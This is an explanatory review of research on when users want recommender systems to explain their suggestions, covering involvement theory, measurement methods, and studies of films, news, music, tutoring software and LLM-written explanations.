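# What users want explained by recommender systems, and how it depends on the stakes of the choice

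## Recommendations, explanations and what makes a choice weighty

A recommender system is software that picks out items a particular user is likely to want. Online shops, streaming services and booking sites use them because their catalogues hold far more than anyone can look through. Many of these sites also show an explanation beside the suggestion, which is a short statement of why the system recommended the item or why the item may suit the user. Most research on explanations has been about how to produce good ones, and much less has been about when people want them, or whether someone renting a flat for two years reads them more often than someone picking a place for lunch. In *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, Tran, Felfernig and colleagues (2023) counted only two earlier studies of users' need for explanations.

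### How a recommender arrives at a suggestion

Item-based collaborative filtering compares items using the ratings people gave them. If users who liked one film nearly always liked another, the system treats the two films as similar, even if it has no information about plot or cast. To predict how a user will rate a film they have not seen, it averages their ratings of similar films, giving more weight to the most similar ones. Suppose a user gave five stars to a film whose similarity to the new one is 0.8, and three stars to a film whose similarity is 0.2. The predicted rating is (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 4.6 stars. The system repeats this calculation for every film the user has not seen and shows the ones with the highest predicted ratings.

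A feature-based recommender describes each item by its properties, such as a restaurant's cuisine, price and food quality, and looks for items that share properties with those the user chose before. Ratings and features are of little use when the user has no history, which is common for choices people rarely make, such as renting a flat. For such choices, designers often use a knowledge-based recommender, which asks users for their requirements and searches for items that meet them.

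Each method has a matching kind of explanation. Tran and colleagues wrote all three kinds for their study of restaurants, tours and rented homes, and shortened versions of their examples would run like this:

- An item-based explanation points to similar items the user liked and to the item's rating: "This tour resembles ones you picked before, and no other tour has a higher predicted rating."
- A feature-based explanation points to features the item shares with earlier choices: "This restaurant is the closest match to Kojani, where you have eaten: Asian food, similar prices, similar quality."
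- A knowledge-based explanation shows how the item meets requirements the user has stated: "This flat is private, has two bedrooms, costs between €700 and €900 a month and lies within a kilometre of the centre, as you asked."

An explanation need not describe how the system chose its recommendation. Tran and colleagues used post-hoc explanations, which a separate model produces after the system has made its recommendation. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, point out that "to explain" can mean either to justify or to make clear by describing. In their view, "It is a funny comedy" may be a perfectly good explanation for a film that the system found by comparing ratings, even though it doesn't show how the system works.

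### What an explanation is for

Whether an explanation is good depends on what someone wants from it. Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven goals for explanations, and later researchers have largely kept their list.

| Goal | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let users correct the system when it is wrong |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system |
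| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions |
| Persuasiveness | Win users over to trying or buying the item |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

These goals can conflict. Suppose a film service prints "starring your favourite actor" beside every film in which that actor appears, including the bad ones. The line is persuasive because more people press play, but it is ineffective because some of them then sit through a film they dislike, which a plainer description would have helped them avoid. Tintarev and Masthoff recount that an early study of film recommendations, by Herlocker and colleagues in 2000, found that this same kind of explanation had a strong persuasive effect.

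Persuasiveness is how far an explanation moves a user towards an item, whether or not the item suits them. Effectiveness is how far it helps them judge the item as they would after trying it or learning more about it. If an explanation persuades people to choose something unsuitable, a film viewer loses an evening, while a tenant may lose a year's rent. Other goals can also conflict. Explaining how the system works may lower trust if its workings turn out to be crude, and a long list of features may lead to a better but slower decision.

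Drawing on earlier literature, Tran and colleagues link item-based explanations to efficiency, feature-based ones to transparency and trust, and knowledge-based ones to persuasiveness and satisfaction. If they are right, a user who prefers one kind of explanation may be choosing between goals as much as between wordings.

### Involvement, and what it is not

Calling a choice weighty conflates several things. Consumer researchers use the more exact term "involvement" for how much a choice matters to the person making it, given its cost, risk, rarity and personal meaning. Stakes, which are what the person could gain or lose by the choice, are one of several sources of involvement.

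Two articles from 1985 shaped the way researchers measure involvement. Zaichkowsky (1985), in *Measuring the Involvement Construct*, treated it as the relevance of a product to a person's needs and values. Her questionnaire has people rate a product on 20 pairs of opposed adjectives, such as important and unimportant, and adds up the answers into a single score. Laurent and Kapferer (1985), in *Measuring Consumer Involvement Profiles*, studied 14 product categories and concluded that there is more than one kind of involvement. They measured its sources instead: the pleasure a product gives, what it signals about its owner, how much a mistake would matter and how likely a mistake is. These measures form a profile, and they held that people with different profiles behave differently even if their overall involvement is similar. Kapferer and Laurent (1985), in *Consumers Involvement Profiles*,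 called high and low involvement "just two situations among many others". A related article, *Consumer Involvement Profiles*, which draws on more than 7,500 interviews about 37 product categories, ranks the source of involvement above its degree in importance.

A later test gives some support to the idea of a profile. Zaichkowsky had found that one underlying factor accounted for most of the shared variation in people's answers, from 65% for jeans to all of it for instant coffee. When García, Olea and colleagues (1996), in *Measuring Involvement from Its Consequences*, gave a Spanish version of her questionnaire to 371 psychology students, the largest factor accounted for only about 35%, and they needed three factors for cars and four for jeans. They could not say what the extra factors meant, so the finding is evidence against using a single score but doesn't establish which parts should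 replace it. They also asked the students to name all the car brands and magazines they could remember. Involvement scores for cars correlated only weakly with the number of brands (0.18) and magazines (0.09) named. How much people say a product matters to them can be a poor guide to how much they have bothered to learn about it.

Involvement in a choice is distinct from its price. In *Behavioral costs as determinants of cost perception and preference formation for gifts*, Robben and Verhallen (1994) described gifts to 112 participants, most of them students. In two of their four experiments, they varied the money spent separately from the time, thought and physical effort, and from the occasion. In one scenario, an acquaintance cycles through heavy rain to find a birthday present, which then costs much less than he had meant to spend. Robben and Verhallen classed this as a high-involvement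 situation with a low financial cost, though they did not ask participants how involved they felt. Conversely, a hospital buyer who renews the same order for gloves every month may commit thousands of euros with hardly a thought.

Involvement also differs from risk, because pleasure and self-image can make people care about a choice even when they have little to lose. A record collector, for example, may care a great deal about finding the right pressing but lose almost nothing by getting the wrong one.

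The confusion with interest in a product is subtler. A person with little interest in washing machines may still worry for days about buying the right one when theirs breaks down. Mittal (1989), in *Measuring Purchase‐decision involvement*, called this concern with the purchase itself purchase-decision involvement and built a separate questionnaire to measure it. Dunković (2016), in *The effectiveness of offering food samples to increase purchase involvement*, lists four parts of this involvement: caring about the choice, seeing differences between brands, thinking it important to pick the right one, and worrying about the outcome. Purchase-decision involvement is temporary and depends on the situation. The same person may be highly involved in choosing a honeymoon hotel and barely involved in choosing one beside an airport.

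### Why experiments label whole categories

Experiments on recommender systems seldom measure any of this person by person, and usually assign a level of involvement to a whole product category instead. Tran and colleagues treated restaurants as low involvement, tours as average and rented accommodation as high. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) used instant coffee as the low-involvement product and hotel bookings as the high-involvement one.

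The practice is attractive partly because an experimenter can show participants a page of hotels but cannot make them care about hotels, and a prototype needs a particular catalogue anyway. Advertising agencies had also long divided products into high and low in a similar way. The division is surely right on average, since most people think harder about a home than about lunch.

However, these averages hide a lot of variation between consumers. A Canadian textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Low-Involvement Versus High-Involvement Buying Decisions and the Consumer's Decision-Making Process*, teaches that involvement "varies by consumer, not by product". In *Clustering Attitudes and Behaviors of High/Low Involvement Grocery Shopper*, Conlin and Labban (2019) sorted 14,807 American grocery shoppers into two groups by their answers to 16 questions about attitudes and habits. The more involved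 group contained 53% of them, although researchers had long treated grocery shopping as a standard case of low involvement. A single label for the category therefore lumps together people who shop in quite different ways. The method separates shoppers relative to one another, so the figure does not mean that half of all shoppers deliberate over groceries as they would over a mortgage.

Tran and colleagues recognised that a tour can be a weighty choice for someone who is afraid of travelling, so they asked participants to imagine a trip of two or three days on a small budget. This gave everyone the same scenario, though participants could still feel differently about it. The label a choice gets also depends a lot on such details, since Halimeh and colleagues count a hotel booking as high involvement while Tran and colleagues count a short budget tour as average.

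Comparisons between categories are also hard to interpret because coffee and hotels differ in price, in the number of features worth comparing, in how often people buy them and in how much buyers already know. Any of these differences, or involvement itself, could be the reason people treat explanations differently in the two cases. Finding no difference may only mean that the involvement labels didn't match how much the participants cared.

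### Three ways of measuring a need for explanation

The need for an explanation is at least as hard to measure as involvement. The easiest method is to ask people whether they want an explanation, or how important one is to them, which gives their stated need. Researchers can ask this about any product, including products that have no recommender. But saying yes doesn't commit respondents to anything, and few people will tell a researcher that they would rather not know.

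Another method is to put the explanation behind a button and measure the opening rate, which is the share of users who press it. Pressing takes a little effort, and Tran and colleagues expected that users would sometimes choose not to. The opening rate is therefore better evidence of what people do than a questionnaire is, but it can be hard to interpret. Some users may open an explanation out of curiosity, or because the recommendation looks wrong. Others may leave it closed and still be glad it is there. Halimeh and colleagues cite earlier findings that some users feel a system is transparent and trustworthy without consulting its explanations, as long as they know they could.

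To learn whether an explanation helped a user, researchers have to look at the choice itself, because questionnaires and click counts can't show this. They can, for instance, compare the user's opinion of an item after reading the explanation with their opinion after trying it. Tintarev and Masthoff call this objective effectiveness. They distinguish it from perceived effectiveness, which researchers measure by asking people whether an explanation helped, and warn that the answers may partly reflect how much people enjoyed using the system. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 publications on how users respond to explanations, also lists subjective ratings separately from objective measures such as accuracy and task time.

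The most informative measure is hardest to obtain when the stakes are highest. A participant can watch a film and rate it again the same afternoon, but cannot buy a house just for an experiment. Tintarev and Masthoff note that an earlier study of property recommendations could hardly establish whether people would have liked the homes they favoured. Evidence about weighty choices therefore comes more from what people say and what they click.

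### The claim about weightier choices

People may pay more attention to explanations when a choice matters more, as research on advertising suggests. Celsi and Olson (1989), in *The Effects of Felt Involvement on Consumers' Attention and Comprehension Processes*, found that people who felt more involved with a product paid more attention to its advertisements, worked harder to understand them, focused more on the product information and thought more about what it meant. Involvement here means a feeling of personal relevance, which may come from a lasting interest or from the immediate situation.

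Researchers have also applied the idea of involvement to recommender systems. Halimeh and colleagues state that involvement "governs how carefully users weigh the information they are given". Tran and colleagues are more cautious and only assume that users' needs for explanations will differ between kinds of item, and that buyers facing a high-involvement decision may spend time comparing features, prices and warranties.

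Unlike an advertisement, an explanation in a recommender often sits behind a button, so people must choose to open it before they can read it. It is also only one of several sources of information. Someone choosing a flat has photographs, a floor plan and usually a viewing, and may study all of these closely while ignoring the sentence about why the system picked the flat. People may therefore take more care over a choice without being more interested in the recommender's reasons for it.

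The claim also has three versions, one for each way of measuring need. As a choice becomes weightier, people may be more likely to say they want an explanation, to open one, or to choose better because of it. Any of these could be true while the other two are false, so a questionnaire in which people call explanations important for buying a house is evidence only about the first.

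## Everyday software: how often people want an explanation at all

Two older studies of everyday software differ widely on how often people want an explanation. *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (Lim and Dey, 2009) showed 250 people scenarios involving four applications that sense something about a user's circumstances and act on it unasked. Asked what they would like to know, 72.5% wanted some information. *Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012) interviewed 21 people about "low-cost" systems they already used daily, then had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks. The diary keepers wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

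"Low-cost" here refers to decisions where a poor suggestion from the software does the user little harm. *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam and Conati, 2019) gives Google's search suggestions as an example.

### Counting people and counting moments

Part of the gap may arise because 72.5% is a share of people and 7% is a share of diary entries. Suppose each entry independently had a 7% chance of recording a wish for an explanation. Someone who made 18 entries over a fortnight would then have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁸) of wanting an explanation at least once.

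Real entries would be less evenly spread, because some people are more curious than others. With only 14 diary keepers, two or three could account for much of the 7%. The arithmetic also doesn't remove the gap, since Lim and Dey's participants were responding to particular scenes, not looking back over two weeks. But it shows why designers can infer little about how often people would open an explanation from the fact that a large share say they want information.

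Familiarity probably matters too. Bunt and colleagues' interviews showed that people do not always need an explanation to understand a system. Someone who has seen thousands of search suggestions has a rough idea of where they come from, even if they couldn't describe the algorithm. Lim and Dey's participants had only a scenario to judge from. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey of 66 people, in which eleven responses linked a need for explanation to using a function for the first time, or for the first time since an update. If needs arise mostly at first use, a diary about familiar software will contain few of them.

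### How asking changes the answer

The way researchers ask also affects how much demand they find. Some people say yes to any explanation on offer, which Deters and colleagues, following earlier work, call the "why-not mentality". Open questions avoid this problem but introduce hypothetical bias, because respondents have to imagine what they would have wanted. Lim and Dey's question was open, but it still implied that there was something to want. Participants also answered it when they had nothing to do except think about the application, whereas a person using a messaging program is usually trying to send a message.

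Lim and Dey also found that people wanted more kinds of information once they knew these existed. This makes sense, because someone who doesn't know that a program can estimate its certainty will not ask how certain it is. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) describes a similar case at a German IT consulting company, where staff said what they wanted explained in their personnel software. Some answered freely first, then saw a list of types of explanation need, with examples, and added to their answers.

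| How staff answered | People | Needs named before the list | Needs named in total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 9 | 103 | 147 | 43% |
| Online survey | 188 | 409 | 471 | 15% |

None of the nine interviewees raised security or privacy before seeing the list, but afterwards they raised three such needs. The list may have reminded them of real needs, or it may have suggested answers. Some of the increase may also have come from having a second turn, since the average time spent on the task, including the introduction, rose from under 11 minutes to over 20.

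Whether people were interviewed or surveyed affected how many needs they named more than whether they had seen the list. Before seeing it, interviewees named about eleven needs each and survey respondents about two, although both groups were discussing the same software. An interviewer waiting for another answer strongly prompts people to give one. Even the survey average is probably too high as a measure of demand, because Klünder excluded 89 of the 277 completed questionnaires for irrelevant answers, which ranged from nonsense to statements such as "I have no needs". Counting all 89 as naming nothing would lower the average from 2.2 needs to 1.5. The exclusion was reasonable for a study comparing ways of collecting needs, but it hides how common it is to want no explanation.

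People can even produce long lists of explanation needs for software they are only reading about. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), 13 people read twelve use cases, which are written accounts of the steps in using a piece of software, and noted where they needed an explanation. Two researchers identified 153 needs in these notes, or about twelve per reader. This method is good for finding places where software might confuse someone, but it can't show how many of those places would trouble someone using the software.

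Asking about real experiences seems to give smaller numbers. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked open questions about past use to avoid leading people into saying yes. They collected 315 needs from participants, whom Klünder reports numbered 84, or just under four needs each. The 66 people in the survey by Deters and colleagues could report up to five needs for each of three programs they had recently used. They reported 163, about two and a half each out of a possible fifteen, even though the questionnaire gave an example of every type of need. Some will have forgotten minor puzzles, so the true number may be higher.

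Of these 163 needs, 99 were about how to do something with the software and 35 were about why it behaved as it did. A recommender's explanation answers the second kind of question, so the total overstates the demand for the explanations a film or hotel site might show.

App reviews come closest to a record of what people ask when no researcher is involved. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) searched 1,730 reviews of eight apps for explicit questions or requests for an explanation, leaving out rhetorical ones such as "What the hell?" One coder marked 130 reviews, and 77 (4.5% of the total) remained after two others checked them and the group discussed the doubtful cases. In one, a user could not understand why a credit score had risen by ten points over three months and then fallen by seven.

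This figure is close to Bunt and colleagues' 7%, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Reviews miss many needs, because most people who briefly wonder why an app did something will never write a public review about it. But people who do write reviews may be unusually annoyed, and annoyance often accompanies a need for explanation. Participants in the survey by Deters and colleagues mentioned a negative emotion in over 60% of cases. The diary also prompts people, since they have to stop and think about the software to write an entry. During ordinary use, people may want explanations less than 7% of the time.

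The same difficulty affects what people say about recommenders. The social media users in *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) said they wanted to know how platforms chose content for them and expected explanations to improve their experience. Most had never come across such an explanation, so they were predicting how they would react.

### The effort of opening an explanation

In Bunt and colleagues' interviews, people tended to think that looking at an explanation would take more effort than it was worth. Reading one may take only a few seconds, but people have to spend that time before they know whether the explanation is useful. People responding to a hypothetical scenario don't have to spend it, which is probably one reason they so often say they want an explanation.

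The effort of getting an explanation also depends on the moment and the design. Some participants in *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for recommendations on very small devices, said they would want an explanation only when they had enough attention to spare. On social platforms, explanations can be hard to find. In a study described by the University of Chicago, researchers guided 200 people through tasks that included finding out why an app had shown them a particular ad, and many could not find the platform's page about advertising. If few people open explanations on such a platform, confusing menus may be as much the reason as a lack of curiosity.

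Putnam and Conati's pilot study shows how users' stated need for explanations and their behaviour can differ within a single session. Eight students used a program that teaches an algorithm and gives hints when a student seems to be working ineffectively. Each hint had a button beside it labelled "Explain Hint", and the researchers told the students to look at it at least once. The button only opened a form that asked which kind of explanation the student would like, with "none" as an option.

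The students chose "none" less than 20% of the time, and in a questionnaire afterwards they rated their wish to know why the system gave its hints at 4.4 out of 5. However, they responded to only 51% of the hints. Putnam and Conati warn against counting the other 49% as refusals, since some students may have realised that the button had no explanation behind it, or may not have wanted to give the same feedback twice. Even so, a high rating does not mean that a student pressed the button every time.

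In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a tutoring system offered real explanations for its hints, but six users never opened one. Some said the hint was already clear enough, and others hadn't wanted an explanation. These users received only one to three hints each, so they also had few chances to become curious. Their answers suggest that a good, clearly worded recommendation can remove the need for a separate explanation, in which case a low opening rate would be a sign of success.

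In recent usage logs, how often people opened an explanation also depended on what the screen already showed. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) reports on a tool that explains possible security flaws in program code. The tool shows a short explanation automatically and offers a longer one on request. Only 6 of 16 participants opened the longer version, 12 times in all, but 12 of the 16 opened explanations attached to individual steps in the tool's reasoning, 134 times in all. The study takes the low use of the longer version as evidence that the short one was usually enough, which is plausible but hard to confirm from clicks alone.

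The result also bears on the claim about stakes, since security flaws can be serious. Ten of the 16 participants still never asked for the fuller explanation, but they were in a study and would not face the consequences of a missed flaw.

*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a field study of a mathematics tutor, found that students doing real homework seldom entered the follow-up questions the tutor offered and rarely chose to open a similar practice problem straight after a solution. This evidence is indirect, because follow-up questions and practice problems do not explain why a system made a suggestion. The tutor also broke down for two days during the study, so its usage figures partly reflect technical failure. Still, the students behaved much like Bunt and colleagues' interviewees, who described taking what they came for and skipping the rest.

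### When software does something unexpected

People are more interested in an explanation when software seems to behave wrongly. Lim and Dey found that inappropriate behaviour by an application prompted people to ask why it didn't do what they expected ("why not" questions). If a phone doesn't give a reminder its owner expected, the owner wants to know which condition was missing this time, so a list of the conditions that normally trigger reminders is only partly helpful.

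Deters and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. The system events that participants most often connected with a need for explanation were departures from normal behaviour, such as unusually long loading times and unexpected responses. Their example is a navigation app that suggests a different route from the usual one. Drivers have no reason to ask about the usual route while the app keeps suggesting it.

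Even when the stakes are always high, whether people want an explanation can depend on whether they disagree with the system. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would probably not click for an explanation if the system's estimate of a patient's risk matched their own, but might if the system rated the risk as high and they thought it moderate or low. This is one person's account of what they would do, but if it is typical, the importance of a decision may be a poor guide to whether someone opens an explanation, because people may already agree with most recommendations about important matters.

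This creates a practical problem for experiments on involvement. If a prototype suggests excellent restaurants but odd flats, participants may open more explanations for the flats because the suggestions puzzle them, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for an effect of the higher stakes.

### When something serious has happened

Lim and Dey also found, in their first experiment, that when a situation was critical, such as a fall at home, people asked less about the application and more about the situation itself. A daughter who learns that her father has fallen will want to know whether he is hurt and whether anyone is with him before she asks how the sensors detected the fall. She wants a lot of information, but little of it is an explanation of the system.

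In the second experiment, with 610 people, criticality raised the rated importance of getting an answer by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 13% of the distance from bottom to top. This difference is noticeable but modest, and it reflects the stated need of people who were only reading about an emergency.

It is also hard to tell how much of the difference came from criticality, because Lim and Dey's critical situations belonged to particular applications. A comparison between coffee and hotels has the same weakness. A cleaner test would vary only the stakes within one application.

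Interviews about search engines also offer some support for a link between the stakes of a search and how much people say they need an explanation. Participants in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024) felt no need for explanations in day-to-day searches, and thought explanations would only clutter the page when they wanted a single clear answer. But one would "definitely want to know" why a search engine had shown a particular website in response to a question about blood pressure. Another thought explanations would be very helpful for places to visit, because "I actually have to go to those places". However, the interviewers had to introduce the idea of a search explanation before asking about it, and two participants struggled to grasp it.

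## Films, news and music: what people want explained when little is at stake

Much of the research on explanations concerns films, news and music, where a poor choice does little harm. *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) reports one of the earliest experiments, which compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation. People found a simple bar chart of how viewers with similar tastes had rated the film most convincing, with the ratings grouped into good, neutral and bad. It did better than a chart with a separate bar for each rating from one to five stars, although that chart contained more information.

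Herlocker and colleagues also found that explanations could make people more willing to accept a recommender. But a convincing explanation may not help people choose well. The winning chart showed what other people thought of a film and gave viewers no way to check whether they would like it themselves.

### News readers who wanted reasons but rarely looked at them

Blendle, a Dutch news service, gave its users a daily selection of articles based on their reading habits, plus a few that its editors picked for everyone. In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?*, Ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues (2017) asked 541 of these users whether they would find it useful to know why Blendle had chosen an article for them. Of the 120 who replied, 65 said yes and 24 said "somewhat" (74% combined). But fewer than a quarter of those invited replied, and they were probably more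 curious about recommendations than the rest.

The respondents also rated several kinds of explanation, including a single reason ("Because you like politics"), a combination of reasons and a bar chart. They had no clear favourite. The bar chart scored higher for trust than one of the single reasons (3.5 against 3.0 out of five), but chance alone would produce a few gaps like this across 50 comparisons. None of the differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

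The researchers then ran a 24-day experiment with all of Blendle's users, dividing them at random into two groups. One group could see why an article was recommended by moving the pointer over an "i" icon on its card. Users in this group read 0.33% more articles than the others. If the reasons had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 77% of the time.

Only 9.8% of the users who could see the reasons viewed any during the 24 days. Among users who opened an article, about 1% had looked at the reason for it in the preceding two minutes. The most viewed reason, that the editors considered the article one of the day's best, was not personal to the user. Articles with this reason were at the top of the page, which may be why people noticed their icons.

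The gap between 74% and 9.8% doesn't prove that readers were insincere when they said they wanted explanations. The survey respondents were a small, self-selected group, and some users may never have noticed the icon. Ter Hoeve and colleagues suggest a more prominent design might have changed the result.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how a reason affects someone who reads it. Its published statistics imply that it could reliably detect only an average increase of more than about 2.4% in articles read. Only a tenth of users saw any reasons, so they would have needed to read roughly a quarter more articles to raise the average that much, and a smaller effect on them could easily have been missed.

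Blendle's readers could also easily open an article instead of reading an explanation of why it was recommended, and the service offered refunds to dissatisfied buyers. When an item is this easy to try, knowing why the system picked it saves the user very little.

Visible explanations can also fail to change people's choices. *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders* (Forstner, Starke and Trattner, 2026) reports two online experiments with 150 and 200 people in the United States. Participants chose between an article from their favourite news category and one from their least favourite. Most saw a line beside the less appealing article that addressed a common reason for avoiding news, such as a statement that the article had passed a fact-check or focused on solutions.

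Participants picked the less appealing article 22% of the time in the first experiment and 29% in the second, and none of the lines raised these figures significantly. Yet they rated the lines as fairly useful, at about 3.5 and 3.7 out of five, so people can evidently approve of an explanation without it changing their choice.

Participants who said the line had grabbed their attention were much more likely to pick the article beside it. In the first experiment, the predicted share who picked it rose from 5% at the lowest attention rating to about 50% at the highest. Forstner and colleagues conclude that explanations may have to stand out to have any effect. But they asked about attention after participants had made their choice, and someone already interested in an article may be more likely to read the line beside it. It was also a hard test, because a single sentence had to overcome a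 strong preference for another subject.

*More Than Justifications* analysed 586 answers to open questions about news recommenders. Most participants said that knowing each news item's source was important for trusting the system. More than half were inclined to turn personalisation off, often because they worried about bias or preferred general news. An explanation such as "Because you often read about politics" does little to reassure these readers and may confirm their fear that the system is narrowing what they see.

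### Films that disappoint

Film viewers seem to want explanations most when they dislike a recommendation. In *Do Users Appreciate Explanations of Recommendations?* (2021), an earlier study by Tran and colleagues, people tried out versions of a film recommender online, each with a different type of explanation. The explanations were based on other users' ratings, the films' content, the viewer's demographic group, particular features of a film, or requirements the viewer had stated.

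In one study of film recommendations, users did not always appreciate explanations. They wanted one when they were dissatisfied with the recommended film, and expected it to show how well the film met their preferences. The study also found that the goals of explanations, such as transparency and trust, depended on one another and affected users' overall satisfaction with the recommender.

The link with dissatisfaction fits the evidence from everyday software, where people ask for reasons when a program does something unexpected. It also makes explanations harder to design, because viewers most want to see how well a film fits their tastes when the fit seems poor. Suppose someone who watches quiet dramas gets a recommendation for a film full of car chases. They would not be convinced by an explanation of why the film is perfect for them. It would be more useful to tell them that the system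 relied on three action films played last month, because they might remember that a nephew chose those films. This would help them understand the mistake, and perhaps correct it, but would not make the film more attractive.

This preference for personal fit need not conflict with the success of Herlocker and colleagues' chart of other people's ratings, because the two experiments measured different things. High ratings from similar viewers may persuade someone to try a film, even if that person, when asked, would rather have an explanation about their own preferences.

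### Explanations that mention what someone has watched

Language models can now write a separate explanation for every viewer. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) tested whether such explanations work better when they refer to films the person has already seen. The researchers registered their plan in advance and analysed answers from 759 people in the United States. They excluded many others who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or admitted to answering at random.

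Participants first went through a list of popular films and marked the ones they had seen. They then received recommendations for films they had not seen, with no explanation, a generic one or one that cited their viewing history. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model released in 2023, wrote the explanations, each up to 100 words. A generic explanation of *Interstellar* praised its space travel and its father-daughter scenes, while one that cited viewing history compared it with *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*.

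Participants rated each recommendation on seven-point scales. The last column of the table below compares recommendations whose explanations cited past viewing with those that had no explanation, adjusting for differences between participants and for multiple ratings from the same person.

| What participants rated | No explanation | Generic | Citing past viewing | Adjusted gain from citing past viewing |
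|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 | 0.42 |
| Persuasion and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Practical usefulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 | 0.28 |

The clearest gain was in understanding and trust, about 7% of the scale's range. The gain in willingness to watch was smaller and less certain, plausibly anywhere from almost nothing to about half a point. Feng and colleagues also report significant gains on the other two measures, but these come from simple comparisons of all 2,740 ratings, which treat several ratings from one person as if they came from different people. The adjusted figures, which are more reliable, only weakly support those gains.

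Generic explanations did no better than no explanation. Before adjustment, they made people less willing to watch the films, but this difference was not significant after adjustment. People who saw no explanation already gave high ratings for practical usefulness. Feng and colleagues suggest that a relevant recommendation may be enough to satisfy people's immediate needs, so an explanation adds little.

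Some participants may have been reacting to the humour in the generic texts as well as to the missing personal references, which also makes the two kinds of explanation harder to compare. In the published examples, the generic texts were full of jokes, including one that likened *Interstellar* to a "space burrito". The texts that cited past viewing were lively too, but a larger share of their wording compared the film with others.

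Interviews with 30 participants help explain the ratings. One woman said she trusted the explanation because it mentioned films she had selected and gave accurate details about the characters. A man who disliked his recommendations said he understood that the films weren't for him. An explanation that helps someone reject a film is effective, even though it doesn't persuade them to watch it.

Other interviewees found the explanations redundant or too detailed, and one said that "sometimes too much is overwhelming". Feng and colleagues had limited the number of earlier films behind each recommendation to four, partly to avoid this problem. They found that a longer viewing history was associated with slightly higher ratings, but this doesn't show how many references an explanation should contain, because the analysis pools all three groups, including people whose explanations never mentioned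 their past viewing.

Explanations that refer to past viewing can also be wrong about what the viewer likes. The system had data on which films participants had seen but not on whether they had enjoyed them, and the language model tended to treat watching a film as a sign of liking it. Someone who watched *Gladiator* and hated it would have good reason to distrust a recommendation based on similarity to that film. Feng and colleagues point out that such errors could gradually destroy the trust that personal references create.

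A smaller experiment with 140 people and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave broadly similar results. Newer models might write better explanations, but they would have the same problem if they were given only a list of films and not the viewer's opinion of them.

### Whether tone matters more for trivial choices

When people care little about a choice, the style of an explanation might influence them more than its content. In *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Okoso, Koide and colleagues (2024) expected this to happen with films. They reasoned that people would rely on their impressions when a poor choice carried little risk, and would look for solid information when buying something to use for years.

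The researchers had a language model invent films, hotels and home products such as toasters and cameras, and describe each one in six tones: neutral, attractive, humorous, romantic, formal and simple. In separate groups, 151 people compared pairs of film descriptions, 170 compared hotel descriptions and 149 compared product descriptions. They judged each pair on ten measures, including which description was more convincing and which better showed that the system was honest.

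Contrary to expectations, at least one tone differed significantly from neutral on nine of the ten measures for hotels, three for home products and one for films. Attractive and romantic tones often did well, and a formal tone also helped for hotels. Okoso and colleagues suggest that people choosing a hotel want to imagine a relaxing stay as well as know the facts, while film viewers may care mainly about whether the content suits them.

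Comparing the number of significant results exaggerates the contrast between films and hotels. The attractive tone improved perceived effectiveness by about as much for films as for hotels, and its estimated effect on satisfaction was larger for films, although not statistically significant. The study neither supports the idea that tone matters most when little is at stake nor firmly establishes the opposite. The texts also described randomly chosen items and gave no reason why the items would suit a particular person.

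In the film experiment, extroverts responded more strongly to the attractive and humorous tones, on measures that included transparency. So a tone that has little effect on the average viewer may still appeal to some viewers and not others.

### Listeners who enjoy thinking hard

Personality may also affect whether an explanation helps. Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Millecamp and colleagues (2019) examined how this trait affects people's responses to explanations in a music experiment. Their paper, *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, has the same title as the social media study mentioned earlier.

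The study's 71 participants, all Spotify users, each made two playlists of 15 songs, one for a fun activity and one for relaxing. They did this with two versions of a recommender. Both let them choose an artist and move sliders for qualities such as tempo and danceability. In one version, each song also had a "Why" button that opened a bar chart comparing the song's qualities with the user's settings.

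Participants with a low need for cognition were more confident in the playlist they had made with explanations. Those with the highest need for cognition were less confident with explanations than without. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the reversal itself is less certain because it appeared only in the top quarter of participants, about 18 people. In the quarter below, confidence was almost the same with and without explanations.

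The participants' comments suggest why this might happen. Eight people in the lower half of the scale named the explanations as the most useful part of the system. Millecamp and colleagues think these users put little effort into working out why a song fitted, so the chart gave them a justification they would otherwise have lacked. Three people with a high need for cognition said they didn't need the explanations because the reasons were obvious. Another wrote that seeing how the system chose songs had convinced him that the poor suggestions were the system's fault, not his.

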